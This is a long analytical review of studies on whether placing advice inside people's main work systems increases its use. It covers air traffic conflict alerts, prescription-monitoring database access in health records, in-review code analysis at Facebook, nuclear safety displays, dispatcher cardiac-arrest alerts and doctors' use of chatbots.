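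It is safer to count controllers. Three viewed no advice when the alerts were only on the adjacent display but viewed some when the alerts were in the labels. None did the reverse. But if location made no difference, three changes would all go the same way one time in four, so this isn't strong evidence either.

Software faults add to the uncertainty. When the researchers compared the recorded data with videos of the screens, they found alerts in the records that had never appeared on the display, and others that had supposedly appeared and disappeared within seconds. They corrected what they could, but had to abandon measuring how quickly controllers responded. The percentages depend on both the number of alerts presented and the number viewed. The number viewed is more reliable because each viewing produced a completed form.

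### Did the extra viewing do any good?

Controllers strongly preferred having the alerts on the radar display. On a scale from 1 to 10, those working alone rated the location 3.9 on average when the alerts were only on the adjacent display, 5.9 with the radar list and 8.7 with the labels.

However, of the alerts they viewed, the controllers rated 49% highly useful when they had to look across for them, but only 19% when the alerts were in the labels. That is about 29 highly useful alerts when they had to look across and 18 with the labels, even though they viewed 36 more alerts with the labels. Perhaps they looked across mainly when they already suspected a problem, and clicked on the labels because they were there. That would fit the earlier suggestion that additional openings help less than the first ones. The heaviest users could also have shifted these percentages, and Zingale and colleagues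 suggest that controllers may have judged alerts differently when the alerts were easier to see.

Putting alerts in the aircraft labels on the radar display did not significantly change the traffic controllers handled or their workload. Controllers working alone handled an average of 57.7 aircraft with alerts only on the adjacent display and 57.8 with alerts in the labels, and rated their workload 3.9 and 3.7 out of 10, respectively. The time aircraft spent in the sector was also about the same.

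The experiment also could not have shown an improvement in safety. Across all the sessions, including a separate part of the study that compared monitors, the researchers found only one loss of separation for which a controller was responsible, and it lasted 36 seconds. The test sessions were identical except for the aircraft's call signs. Controllers said that this made events predictable, and remembering where aircraft were going to meet would have left them with little need for a probe.

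The controllers may have been sensible to ignore most of the alerts. The simulation lacked the filters that suppress alerts for aircraft arriving at nearby airports, so it produced more irrelevant alerts than a real centre would. Even among the alerts they thought worth opening, controllers working in pairs rated between 62% and 75% as low in usefulness, depending on the condition.

### When someone sits at the second display

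With a colleague in the associate's seat, the adjacent display is somebody's main display. The nine pairs worked under four conditions.

| Alerts on the radar display | Viewed by radar controller | Viewed by associate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 157 of 396 |
| All, in the list and labels | 65 of 399 | 115 of 402 |
| Only conflicts within six minutes | 15 of 56 | 92 of 341 |
| All, flashing if within six minutes | 51 of 355 | 70 of 364 |

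When alerts appeared only on the associates' own display, associates viewed 40% of them, though two of the nine pairs viewed none. That is more than twice the share viewed by controllers who worked alone and had to look across at that display. The two groups were different people with different jobs, and associates don't talk to pilots, but the difference suggests that controllers neglect the second display largely because it belongs to a job they have no time for.

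When the alerts also appeared on the radar display, the radar controllers viewed 65 of them and the associates viewed 42 fewer than before, so their combined total rose only from 157 to 180. Some of the radar controllers' viewing therefore replaced viewing by the associates. Pairs differed as much as individuals did. One pair viewed 20 alerts over the four conditions and another viewed 109.

The third condition tested whether controllers would view a larger share of alerts if the radar display showed fewer. The display showed an alert only if the software predicted that two aircraft would come within 6 nautical miles of each other in the next 6 minutes. This cut the average number of alerted aircraft pairs on the radar display from 43 to 6, and the share that radar controllers viewed rose from 16% to 27%.

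The percentage of alerts viewed can rise even if controllers pay no more attention to them. In an invented example, a controller who opens 2 of 6 urgent alerts and 5 of 37 others has opened 7 of 43, or 16%. If the software removes the 37 others, the same behaviour gives 2 of 6, or 33%. The actual number of alerts viewed fell from 65 to 15, which is fewer than two per controller in 45 minutes. The researchers had also added menus that coloured each possible altitude, speed and heading according to whether it would lead to a conflict, so controllers could learn about conflicts without opening an alert. The clearest benefit of showing only imminent conflicts is that the controllers liked it and lost little, since they had ignored most of the other alerts.

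In the fourth condition, urgent alerts flashed faster as the conflict came closer. Radar controllers viewed only 14% of the alerts in this condition and described the flashing as too intrusive. A flashing label gets noticed, but a controller can still decide that filling in a form about it isn't worth the time.

### A second experiment in 2016

Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, considered two explanations for why the earlier experiment found no effect on performance. Location may really make no difference, or it may matter only under a heavy workload, when a good warning helps most and a false one does the most harm. They therefore chose a busy sector, modelled on one run from Indianapolis, and varied the traffic between 33% and 125% of the level at which the FAA treats a sector as potentially overloaded.

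Eight controllers with an average of 26 years' experience took part. After a day of training, each worked alone through 12 sessions of 50 minutes. In some sessions the alerts appeared only on the associate's display. In others they also appeared on the radar display, in a list and as a coloured square with a number in each affected aircraft's label. Clicking on the square drew the two predicted paths and highlighted where the aircraft would come too close.

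The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar display. They rated it as more useful there, and observers with air traffic experience gave them higher marks for using it at the right moments and in good time. With an alert on the radar display, controllers also took less than half as long, on average, to correct altitude instructions to pilots that turned out to be poor choices.

Controllers also said they were more likely to believe an alert and act on it when it was on the radar display, possibly because checking it takes less effort when the two aircraft are on the same screen. If so, location affects whether people follow advice as well as whether they see it, and the 80% and 40% held fixed in the first section's worked example would both change.

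However, the observers rated the controllers' situation awareness, their grasp of where the aircraft were and what would happen next, as somewhat lower when the alerts were on the radar display. They thought controllers were reacting to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves. This may not matter when the probe is right, but if it misses a conflict, a controller who has stopped searching is less likely to find it.

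### How much weight can the 2016 results bear?

The finding that controllers used the probe in only one location rests on performance data and on ratings by the controllers and observers. This evidence is less direct than the earlier count of opened alerts, but it avoids the problems with the rating form. Each observer followed the same controller through every session, so a strict observer could not make one condition look worse than another. But the observers almost certainly noticed where the alerts were, and any who expected alerts on the radar display to get more use may have scored accordingly. Such expectations are harder to use as an explanation for the lower situation awareness scores, unless the observers also expected a controller with more help to search less.

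The faster corrections are the best evidence that location can improve the work itself. But this evidence comes from eight people, and only from occasions when someone had given a poor instruction. Willems and colleagues also examined many other measures, including losses of separation, radio traffic, time in the sector and brain activity. With so many comparisons, one or two may favour the radar display by chance. A replication would help settle this, particularly if it specified correction time as its main measure in advance.

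A fault in the set-up spoiled part of the experiment, which was meant to vary how reliable the alerts were. The software kept two of the settings the same throughout, and the controllers received less reliable alerts than those in real control centres. The analysis concentrates on six of the 12 sessions, which ran mostly as planned. The locations can still be compared, and the result is in one respect more impressive, because the controllers used the alerts on the radar display despite their poor quality. But better alerts might have given them more reason to look across at the second display, so the fault could exaggerate the effect of location.

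All eight controllers came from the National User Team for the FAA's en route automation system, which includes the probe. They presumably know the software better than most of their colleagues do, and may want it to succeed, so their enthusiasm for alerts on the radar display is weaker evidence than it would be from controllers picked at random. Yet even they do not consult the probe on the second display when they are busy, so their colleagues probably don't either.

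The two experiments provide reasonable evidence that controllers working alone make little use of advice on an adjacent display. Their results agree even though one counted clicks and the other used ratings and performance data. The evidence for better performance is much weaker, since the first experiment found no improvement.

### The probe in real control centres

Corker and colleagues also watched controllers use the probe in four control centres. They found that planning and evaluating flight paths, one of its main intended uses, was not a significant part of how controllers used it. The display's location can't be the whole reason, because the developers had built the tool for the associates, who had it right in front of them.

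Training may be part of the explanation. The courses the researchers attended taught controllers how to operate the probe, but not how to fit it into their existing work. Early use is also hard to interpret, because the controllers' union and the FAA had agreed on financial incentives for introducing the probe on time and on limited immunity for errors. Controllers may have had it switched on for reasons that had little to do with its advice.

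Controllers made little use of the probe for planning, but Corker and colleagues cite an evaluation that credited it with shorter routes and with helping controllers grant pilots' requests. A controller answering a request already has a reason to consult the tool, whereas an alert on a second display has to draw attention away from the radar before the controller knows there is anything to check.

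The FAA planned to bring the probe's advice to the radar position. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, describe conflict detection as one of several functions that would become available there. They went beyond detection and tested software with 12 controllers that proposed a solution to a potential conflict as soon as the controller began to enter an instruction. The advice appeared during an action the controller was already taking, so there was no separate display to remember to check. The controllers resolved potential conflicts quickly with this help and mostly liked it, but their workload did not change, nor did the time or distance that aircraft flew in the sector.

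In 2016, more than a decade after the visits to the four centres, the operational system still sent the probe's alerts only to the associate position. Willems and colleagues noted that controllers disagreed about whether the alerts belonged on the radar display, and that nobody had established how reliable the alerts would have to be to appear there. The researchers recommended adding the red alerts to the radar display and leaving out the yellow ones, which the controllers had found a nuisance.

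## What happens when the same advice is moved into the system people already use?

The FAA's controllers used the conflict probe more when its alerts were on the radar display, but only 17 people took part in those solo comparisons. Hospitals and software companies have made similar changes for hundreds of staff during ordinary work, and people usually consult the advice more often afterwards. The reason is harder to identify because such a change can remove steps, show the advice at a better moment and fill in data that people used to type, all at the same time.

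### Four steps to look up a patient

A prescription drug monitoring program, or PDMP, is a state database of the controlled drugs each patient has been getting, as reported by pharmacies. According to *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, every US state has one, and the vast majority require prescribers to check it before prescribing an opioid.

A prescription history is information rather than advice, although some versions add a calculated risk score. It is still a good test of placement because its content is much the same wherever the doctor opens it.

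For years, most doctors could reach the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) database only through a state website. *The Impact of a PDMP-EHR Data Integration combined with Clinical Decision Support* (Calcaterra, Butler and colleagues, 2022) lists four steps that a version built into the electronic health record (EHR) removes: logging in to the website, finding and typing in the patient's details, narrowing the search to the right person, and waiting for the results.

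In a usability test in Massachusetts, 17 emergency clinicians needed an average of 4.2 minutes and 50 clicks to review one patient on the state website. At that rate, a doctor who prescribes opioids to five patients in a shift would spend about 21 minutes on the website. Finding a medication history in a service built into their own record system took the clinicians about 1.5 minutes and 10 clicks.

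### Do doctors look more often?

Oregon Health & Science University put one-click access to the state database into the health record at its 12 primary care clinics in 2019. It added no alerts or reminders, so this is a fairly direct test of making the database easier to reach. Four clinics got the link in May, four in July and four in September. An outside event is unlikely to explain any change, since it would have had to affect each group of clinics just when that group got the link.

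Hartung, Kassakian and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Integration in the Electronic Health Record*, found that searches rose from 1.43 to 3.94 per clinician per month. The rise came quickly in all three groups. Among the quarter of clinicians who had used the database least, searches rose from 0.07 a month, or about one every 14 months, to 2.55. People selected for unusually low figures tend to move back towards the average anyway, but these clinicians ended up well above the earlier overall average of 1.43.

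The clinicians wrote about 17 opioid prescriptions a month each, so even after the change they still searched less than once for every four prescriptions. Some of those prescriptions were presumably repeats for patients they knew well.

A large health system in Massachusetts made a similar change in May 2018. Weiner, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of Single Click Access*, counted 208,684 searches in the six months before the change and 298,478 in the six months after, a rise of 43%. The study had no comparison group.

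The best evidence that built-in access causes the increase in searches comes from Minnesota. In *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 43 primary care clinics, 21 of which got access to the program from within the patient record. Among the 309 clinicians who agreed to share their search counts, searches rose by 68% in the clinics with built-in access and by 5% in the others.

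| Setting | Searches per clinician per month, before | After | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 12 clinics | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 175% |
| Massachusetts, one health system | 10.9 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 43% |
| Minnesota, 21 clinics with built-in access | 8.8 | 14.8 | 6.0 | 68% |
| Minnesota, 22 clinics without it | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 5% |

The Massachusetts figures are totals divided by the study's 3,185 prescribers, while the other rows are estimates from statistical models, so the levels are only roughly comparable. Still, the table shows why published effects look so different. Oregon had by far the largest relative increase but the smallest absolute one, because its clinicians had hardly used the database before. Built-in access that "nearly tripled" use may therefore have changed behaviour less than access that raised use by 43%.

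The Minnesota clinicians also made fewer searches on the old website and asked assistants to make fewer for them. The totals in the table include all three kinds of search, so the increase is not just a switch from one route to another. After about six months, an independent committee reviewed the interim results and recommended giving every clinic the tool. Trials that end early because of interim results tend to overstate effects somewhat, but this effect is large and the estimate is fairly precise.

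Four months into the trial, a state law began requiring a search before any initial opioid prescription. Searches rose in both groups of clinics, but apparently much less than they had with built-in access. Neprash and colleagues also cite a study from another state, where prescribers searched the database for only 52% of the opioid prescriptions that legally required a search.

### Fewer steps or a reminder?

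The Minnesota tool saved clinicians a login and displayed a reminder if the patient had received at least three opioid prescriptions in the past year, including one in the past six months. Neprash and colleagues say their trial can't show whether the time it takes to search mattered more than the attention it takes to remember to search.

*Implementation of Electronic Health Record Integration and Clinical Decision Support* (Hoppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that introduced the changes one at a time in five university-affiliated emergency departments. At first, doctors had to use the website. The departments then put the database into the health record, later added a risk score, and then added an interruptive alert telling doctors to review the database when they prescribed an opioid. Finally, they removed the alert but kept everything else.

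Putting the database into the record did not increase its use. The score and the interruptive alert were each associated with a modest increase. Use was highest while the alert was on, alongside the score and built-in access, but even then the typical clinician reviewed the database before only 23.8% of opioid prescriptions.

Easier access helped in Oregon's clinics but not in these emergency departments. Perhaps primary care doctors, who often manage a patient's pain for years, already wanted to check the database but found the website too slow. Emergency doctors may prescribe a few days' supply without thinking of the database, and removing steps helps only people who have already thought of looking. A button that never changes, even when a patient is at risk, is also easy to overlook. But this explanation came after the results, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

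Removing the alert comes close to the test suggested at the end of the section on effort. If doctors had neglected the database only because they hadn't learned how useful it was, many should have kept consulting it once the alert was gone. EMOttawa (2025), an emergency medicine blog that reviewed the study, notes that the alert had only limited effects after its removal. By then opening the database took little effort, so the alert probably worked mainly by reminding doctors to look. It's also possible that they learned what the database offered and decided it was seldom worth opening.

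### Does looking more often change what doctors prescribe?

In Oregon, searches nearly tripled while the number of opioid prescriptions stayed about the same. Hartung and colleagues also found no significant change in high-dose prescriptions or in two risky drug combinations. The only one of their five measures that improved was the share of patients who received at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four different prescribers within 180 days.

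If built-in access had no effect and the five measures were independent, at least one would show a result that strong about one time in ten. But an effect is also most plausible on this measure, because doctors usually know what they have prescribed themselves and need the database to find out what others have prescribed.

Comagine Health's *Impact of PDMP-EHR Integration on Risky Opioid Prescribing* (2024) reports a similar pattern across Oregon. Before health-care organisations gained built-in access, the share of their opioid patients with four or more prescribers was rising, and afterwards it fell. Three other measures showed no significant change in trend. A fifth, the rate of large first prescriptions, fell more slowly than before, possibly because it had already fallen so far. This analysis had no comparison group and probably covers some of the same patients as Hartung's, so it offers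 only partial confirmation.

The total number of prescriptions may not show whether doctors are using the database well. A doctor who finds four recent prescriptions from other doctors may decide against a fifth, while one who finds none may prescribe with more confidence, leaving the total unchanged. In the emergency departments, Hoppe and colleagues found that reviewing the database was not associated with fewer opioid prescriptions overall, but was associated with fewer for patients who had already had many. The odds of a new prescription were 8% lower for each earlier one, or about a third lower for a patient with five. However, doctors chose which patients to look up, and may have chosen those they already had doubts about.

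A computer can also run the search without anyone asking. MITRE's *Integrating an Emergency Department with a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (2012) describes an early pilot in Indiana. When a patient checked in, the hospital's system requested the patient's history from the state database and stored it for use during the visit, so the doctor didn't have to log in, type or search.

Washington State introduced automatic searches in 86 emergency departments between 2013 and 2015. *Effect of Automated Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Queries* (2018) compared almost 1.2 million visits before and after the change and found no reduction in opioid prescribing. It also found no reduction among patients with a history of high-risk opioid use, and the data make a reduction of more than about 10 prescriptions per 1,000 visits unlikely in that group. The result was the same when the analysis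 included only visits with a confirmed search. A confirmed search proves only that the computer fetched the patient's prescription history. As with the kidney score at the Charité, prescribing data alone can't show whether doctors read the history and prescribed as before or never read it.

Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead, as a result from Denver shows. Calcaterra and colleagues gave 123 primary care clinicians a program that displayed the database inside the health record. The share of opioid patients with a high-dose prescription fell from 27.6% to 6.9%, a drop of 75%. But the share also fell among clinicians without the program, by 40% in the same health system and by 55% elsewhere in the city.

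The researchers attribute the general decline to other efforts against the opioid epidemic. Some of it may also come from comparing the six months before the change with the 18 months after it. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients who stay on high doses for years, and each month another 100 people come in for a single low-dose prescription. In six months, 100 of its 700 opioid patients get a high dose, or 14%. In 18 months, 100 of 1,900 do, or 5%, even though no doctor has changed how they prescribe. The comparison groups were measured over the same unequal periods, which makes them useful here. But they started from much lower levels, so they can't show how much of the remaining difference the program caused.

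Easier access might increase prescribing in some places. Neprash and colleagues point out that laws requiring a search may have reduced opioid prescribing by informing doctors or by making opioids a nuisance to prescribe. If the nuisance caused most of the reduction, a one-click search would remove part of the deterrent. Doctors would then be better informed but prescribe more, and whether patients were better off would depend on which prescriptions doctors resumed writing.

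### Bug reports that programmers ignored, then fixed

The largest reported effect of moving advice comes from software engineering. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes Infer, a program that looks for errors in source code without running it. At first, Infer checked all the code in Facebook's Android app every night and listed the problems it found. The Infer team reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20–30 problems to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the team believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

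The team then moved the reports into code review, where a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change before it joins the main code. Infer now checked each proposed change and posted its comments in the review tool, next to those of human reviewers. Programmers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Twenty or thirty reports is a small number, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Programmers willing to fix 70% of the listed problems would almost certainly have fixed more than a few. However, the account comes from people who built the tool and describes one company's experience rather than a controlled experiment. Distefano and colleagues note that a Google paper also reports benefits from showing such warnings during code review.

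Facebook's programmers were not surprised, for two reasons. To deal with a report about old code, they have to stop their current work and recall how that code works, whereas during a review they already have the code in mind. A report about old code may also go to someone who had nothing to do with the problem, since whoever caused it may have left the company, while a comment on a new change nearly always reaches the person who just wrote it.

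Neither explanation is mainly about the number of clicks. Besides moving to a new place, the reports arrived within about 15–20 minutes of the programmer submitting the change and went to a better-chosen person. They also covered a different set of problems. The nightly list covered the whole app, including errors that had sat in the code for a long time without anyone complaining. In review, Infer by default reported only errors that the new change would introduce, which are easier to fix and harder to dismiss as someone else's. A human reviewer could also see the comment and ask about it before approving the change. So the jump from almost nothing to 70% is good evidence for putting advice into the review with all these changes combined, but it doesn't show what the same reports would have achieved in the same place a week later.

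A separate list can work if going through it is somebody's job. Facebook's security engineers used the interface of another analyser, Zoncolan, to search and sort all its warnings, and they also received warnings about changes still under review. Engineers acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, though Distefano and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two routes. These engineers resemble the controllers in the associate's seat, who used the second display as their main one.

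### What reviews of AI trials can say about integration

If placement matters this much, AI tools built into people's normal workflow should do better in trials than separate tools. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomized trials and classed 40 as positive. The 15 trials of tools that predict outcomes or support decisions had mixed results, and the reviewers conclude that the effectiveness of such tools depends on their integration into the workflow.

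That conclusion is plausible, but the reviewers drew it from reading the trials and did not test it statistically. No two trials evaluated the same system in the same clinical setting, so the tools that succeeded and those that failed differed in their models, their patients and the decisions they supported, as well as in how well they were integrated. A hospital that takes the trouble to build a tool into its records may also train its staff better. Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the trials randomized whether people had the AI, not whether it was integrated.

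The review's rules also limit what it could find about placement. It included only trials that compared AI with usual care or another non-AI approach, so a trial that tested one AI tool in two different places would not have qualified. And its definition of clinical decision support describes tools integrated into clinical workflows or health records, which leaves less variation in placement to study.

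Most of the studies that Waldock and colleagues reviewed also had no data on workflow, so they can't help anyone compare use between locations.

### How to tell the changes apart

Most of the studies above changed several things together.

| Change | Fewer steps | Better timing or a reminder | Data filled in automatically | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in access, Oregon clinics | Yes | No | Yes | Large relative increase |
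| Built-in access, emergency departments | Yes | No | Probably | No increase |
| Alert added later, emergency departments | No | Yes | No | Modest increase |
| Built-in access with reminder, Minnesota | Yes | Yes | Yes | Clear increase |
| Automatic searches, Washington | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Not reported |
| Reports moved into code review, Facebook | Possibly | Yes | No | From almost none fixed to over 70% |

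Introducing changes one at a time, as the emergency departments did, seems like the obvious solution. But the order can decide which change gets the credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians search a database this many times a month:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Separate website | 7 | 8 |
| One click in the record | 9 | 15 |

The one-click link and the reminder each do little alone, because a reminder to use a slow website annoys people and a fast link doesn't help people who forget it. The link alone adds 2 searches and the reminder alone adds 1, but together they add 8, raising the total from 7 to 15. A hospital that introduces one and then the other will therefore credit most of the gain to whichever came second. A trial like Minnesota's measures only the totals with neither change and with both, so it can't separate their effects. The emergency departments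 always had the link before the alert, so their results can't rule out that the alert works only when the link is already there.

Researchers can fill in all four cells with a factorial design, which randomly assigns clinics to every combination of built-in access and the reminder. The Minnesota trial used a factorial design, but its two factors were the built-in database and an intervention on how doctors choose treatments, and every clinic with built-in access also got the reminder. Giving the reminder to half of the clinics with built-in access and half of those without it would have separated the two effects.

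The effect of filling in patient details automatically is harder to isolate, since much of what a one-click link saves is typing. A hospital could isolate that effect by giving all its doctors password-free access to the database but filling in the patient's details for only half of them. The difference between the two groups would be the effect of the typing alone.

To isolate the effect of placement on how developers respond to Facebook's reports, a test would need to keep the problems and the people the same. Infer could check every new change and immediately send each report to the change's author, by email for half of the changes and in the review tool for the rest. Any difference in the share of problems fixed would then come from where the reports appeared. Posting some of the review tool comments a day late would measure the effect of timing.

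Health systems usually roll out new software to their clinics in batches, so researchers can often randomize the order with little extra effort. Hartung and colleagues studied a staggered rollout whose order wasn't random, and they acknowledge that the groups of clinics may have differed in ways they didn't know about. They also had no data on how much time the link saved, which would have helped explain why some clinicians responded and others didn't.

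Placement is harder to isolate with language models than with prescription databases, because building a model into the record system can also change its advice. A prescription database returns the same history whether a doctor or a computer enters the patient's identifying details, but a model's answer depends on everything it receives. A built-in model that reads the entire record will often give different advice from a chatbot that receives two lines typed by a doctor, and it may get more use simply because its advice is better. To measure placement alone, researchers could have the model write its comment from the full record in both cases, and vary only where the comment appears and what the doctor has to do to open it.

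## Why do some built-in aids go unused while people seek out separate ones?

Building a prescription database into the health record usually led doctors to search it more often, but placement alone doesn't determine which tools doctors use. Emergency doctors in the United States have mostly ignored a heart-failure tool in their record system, while trainee doctors in Germany regularly ask chatbots clinical questions on their personal devices.

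### A heart-failure tool that doctors rarely opened

When patients go to an emergency department because their chronic heart failure has suddenly worsened, doctors admit more than 80% of them to hospital, although up to half of those admitted could safely go home, according to Kripalani, Stolldorf and colleagues (2025) in *Study protocol for the design, implementation, and evaluation of the STRATIFY tool*. STRATIFY is a statistical model that uses eight facts collected on arrival, including one from a heart tracing and four from blood tests, to identify patients with a low risk of death or serious complications within 30 days. The version in the health record, STRATIFY-CDS, calculates the risk and recommends whether to admit the patient.

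The designers worked for 20 months to fit the tool to its users. They visited emergency departments, interviewed 18 staff, and had 18 doctors and nurses try the tool on sample cases in half-hour sessions. They noted any trouble the testers had, including in clicking through to the score, then revised the design and tested it again.

Clinicians nevertheless used the tool in only 3% of cases in its first three months. *I worry we'll blow right by it* (2025) investigated why by interviewing 10 emergency doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and observing them use the tool in a simulation. All 10 had used it before, between one and 11 times. They liked the main screen but struggled to find the button that opened it. They found the tool less useful when it contradicted their own impression of the patient, and the evidence they then wanted to see was not readily available. The department's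 leaders had approved the tool and staff had been told about it, but colleagues did not strongly expect one another to use it.

People testing a tool in a half-hour session know that it exists and that they are supposed to open it, while a doctor in the middle of a shift has to remember it and find it. A screen can therefore do well in testing even if few doctors ever reach it during their work. STRATIFY-CDS was inside the main system but hard to see, so its low use is only weak evidence that placement doesn't matter.

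We also can't tell from the interviews how much each barrier contributed. Everyone interviewed had found the button at least once, but doctors who had never opened the tool may not have known about it or may have had other reasons for not using it.

STRATIFY-CDS can reduce admissions only by recommending discharge for patients whom doctors would otherwise have admitted, but doctors found the tool less useful when they disagreed with it. With a more visible button, more doctors would see the recommendation, but they would have no better reason to accept it.

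The tool also applies to few patients. Kripalani and colleagues expected to have data on about 7,725 eligible patients from seven departments over four years, or about 23 per department per month. If 20 doctors (an invented number) in a department share these patients equally, each sees about one a month. That is too few to form a habit, and a doctor who found the button last month may have forgotten where it is. Low use of such tools doesn't seem unusual. *Leaving the Tool in the Toolbox*, a conference poster, reports that staff in a busy urban emergency department used a built-in set of standard heart-failure orders in 10.4% of cases.

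### Nuclear displays that operators could not trust

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, control room staff struggled to get an overview of the plant because the instruments they needed were far apart. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required nuclear plants to install a safety parameter display system, which was meant to fix this placement problem by gathering the most important readings in one convenient place.

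NRC staff visited six plants in 1985 to see how the displays were working. NRC's *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986) reports serious availability problems at three of the plants. One person told the inspectors that the system had "never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure". Other displays gave invalid or unreliable readings, and the inspectors thought operators were justified in avoiding them. Some operators said they would not use the display under any circumstances. At three plants, the inspectors could not find out who was supposed to use the display in an emergency.

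Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989), in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, reviewed the displays at 57 reactor units and assessed location and reliability separately. Forty displays were in a convenient location but only 12 were reliable enough, so at least 28 were convenient but not reliable enough. The 17 that failed on location included a screen hung too high in the control room for anyone to read.

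Some of the unreliable displays gave constant false alarms. For example, some programs detected leaks by comparing the water entering the reactor's cooling system with the water leaving it. The programmers had forgotten that some of the water normally goes to the pump seals, so the leak alarm stayed on. Operators who doubted a display had to check other instruments. Lapinsky and colleagues explain that if this happened often enough, operators would start to ignore the display because it added to the work of gathering information. A convenient location helps little if operators have to check every reading elsewhere.

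Operators at the plants with reliable displays generally used them every day. This is partly circular as evidence that reliability matters more than location, because the reviewers judged reliability partly by asking operators about the display. A display that operators rejected was therefore less likely to count as reliable. The plants with reliable displays had also trained their operators before putting the display into service and had tested it with them in simulated emergencies.

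The review doesn't report how often operators used displays in convenient and inconvenient locations. Separating the effect of location from that of reliability would require usage figures for both reliable and unreliable displays in each kind of location. But location can hardly have been the main obstacle at the several plants that told operators not to use the display at all.

Operators can also trust a display too much because they have never seen it fail. At one plant, the main safety alarms could not go off until after the reactor had shut down. The operators did not know this and believed the system was very reliable because it had never given an alarm during normal operation.

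### An alert on the dispatcher's main screen

A randomized trial in Copenhagen is a better test of whether good placement is enough. When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, send an ambulance and explain how to give CPR. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to calls and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could see the alert without clicking on anything and keep working without responding to it.

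Over 16 months, the researchers randomly showed or hid the alert in 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. They analysed 654 of these calls, in which a registry later confirmed a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

However, the trial had little chance of finding a benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a 10-percentage-point improvement, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +7 points, so the alerts may have made no difference or may have prevented most of the misses. Blomberg and colleagues also note that the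 same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them.

The dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 of 318 arrests, even with an alert on their main screen. They didn't have to turn to another display or log in, so something else must have stopped them. They may have been too absorbed in the call to notice the alert, or they may have noticed it and disagreed.

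Dispatchers had some reason to disagree with the alerts, since 82% of those they saw were false and many of the correct ones were unnecessary. If dispatchers would have missed 9.5% of the 318 arrests on their own, only about 30 of the 2,581 alerts, or one in 85, concerned one of those missed arrests. The alerts could also have helped in other calls, because they came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, and that can matter to someone whose heart has stopped.

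For the emergency service, acting on every alert might still be best. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that doing so in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and required 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 for each additional arrest. The service can weigh these totals, but a dispatcher handles one call at a time and finds that the alert is usually wrong.

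Dispatchers also had no easy way to check whether an alert was right. The software did not explain how it reached its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher could not see which of the caller's words had triggered the alert, and could only ask more questions, which dispatchers do anyway. If the alert had displayed the words "he's making a snoring noise", for example, the dispatcher could have asked about the patient's breathing straight away.

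### Why doctors open separate chatbots

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany. Eight used AI daily and seven used it several times a week, mostly through free applications on personal devices. They most often asked for possible diagnoses in unclear cases. They also asked about medicines, such as the right dose or an alternative drug.

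These doctors already had a question when they opened the chatbot. STRATIFY-CDS helps with a decision that the doctor may consider settled, and someone who has decided to admit a patient has no reason to look for a second opinion. Emergency doctors do seek out tools when they have a question. In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure* tool, most of those interviewed used risk calculators, often to settle a specific point about a patient's care. Air traffic controllers similarly found the conflict probe helpful when a pilot's request gave them a reason to check it.

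How convenient a chatbot is also depends on the alternatives. General practitioners often work alone, whereas in a hospital, one trainee explained, "you just call the senior physician". Typing a question may take a minute, but that is quick if the only alternative is waiting for a supervisor or searching through a guideline.

Chatbots answer questions about almost any condition, so a doctor who learns to use one for a rash can also use it for a drug interaction. Narrow tools lack this advantage. Before AI Consult, Penda's health record had automated reminders for some common conditions, but Korom and colleagues report that rule-based systems could not easily cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw.

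Twelve of the trainees had noticed false or contradictory answers from the chatbot, such as invented references, but they kept using AI. The nuclear operators gave up on displays that made mistakes, probably because they needed accuracy more than the trainees did. A doctor who asks for five possible diagnoses can discard four bad suggestions and still benefit from one she hadn't thought of, but an operator who reads a pressure on a screen needs it to be correct.

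This tolerance depends on being able to spot bad suggestions. Twelve trainees said they checked answers against guidelines or other standard sources, though we can't tell from the interviews how often they did so on a busy day. Nine said they relied on their own medical knowledge to judge the answers. Doctors are therefore least able to check a chatbot on the subjects they know least about, where they are also most likely to want help.

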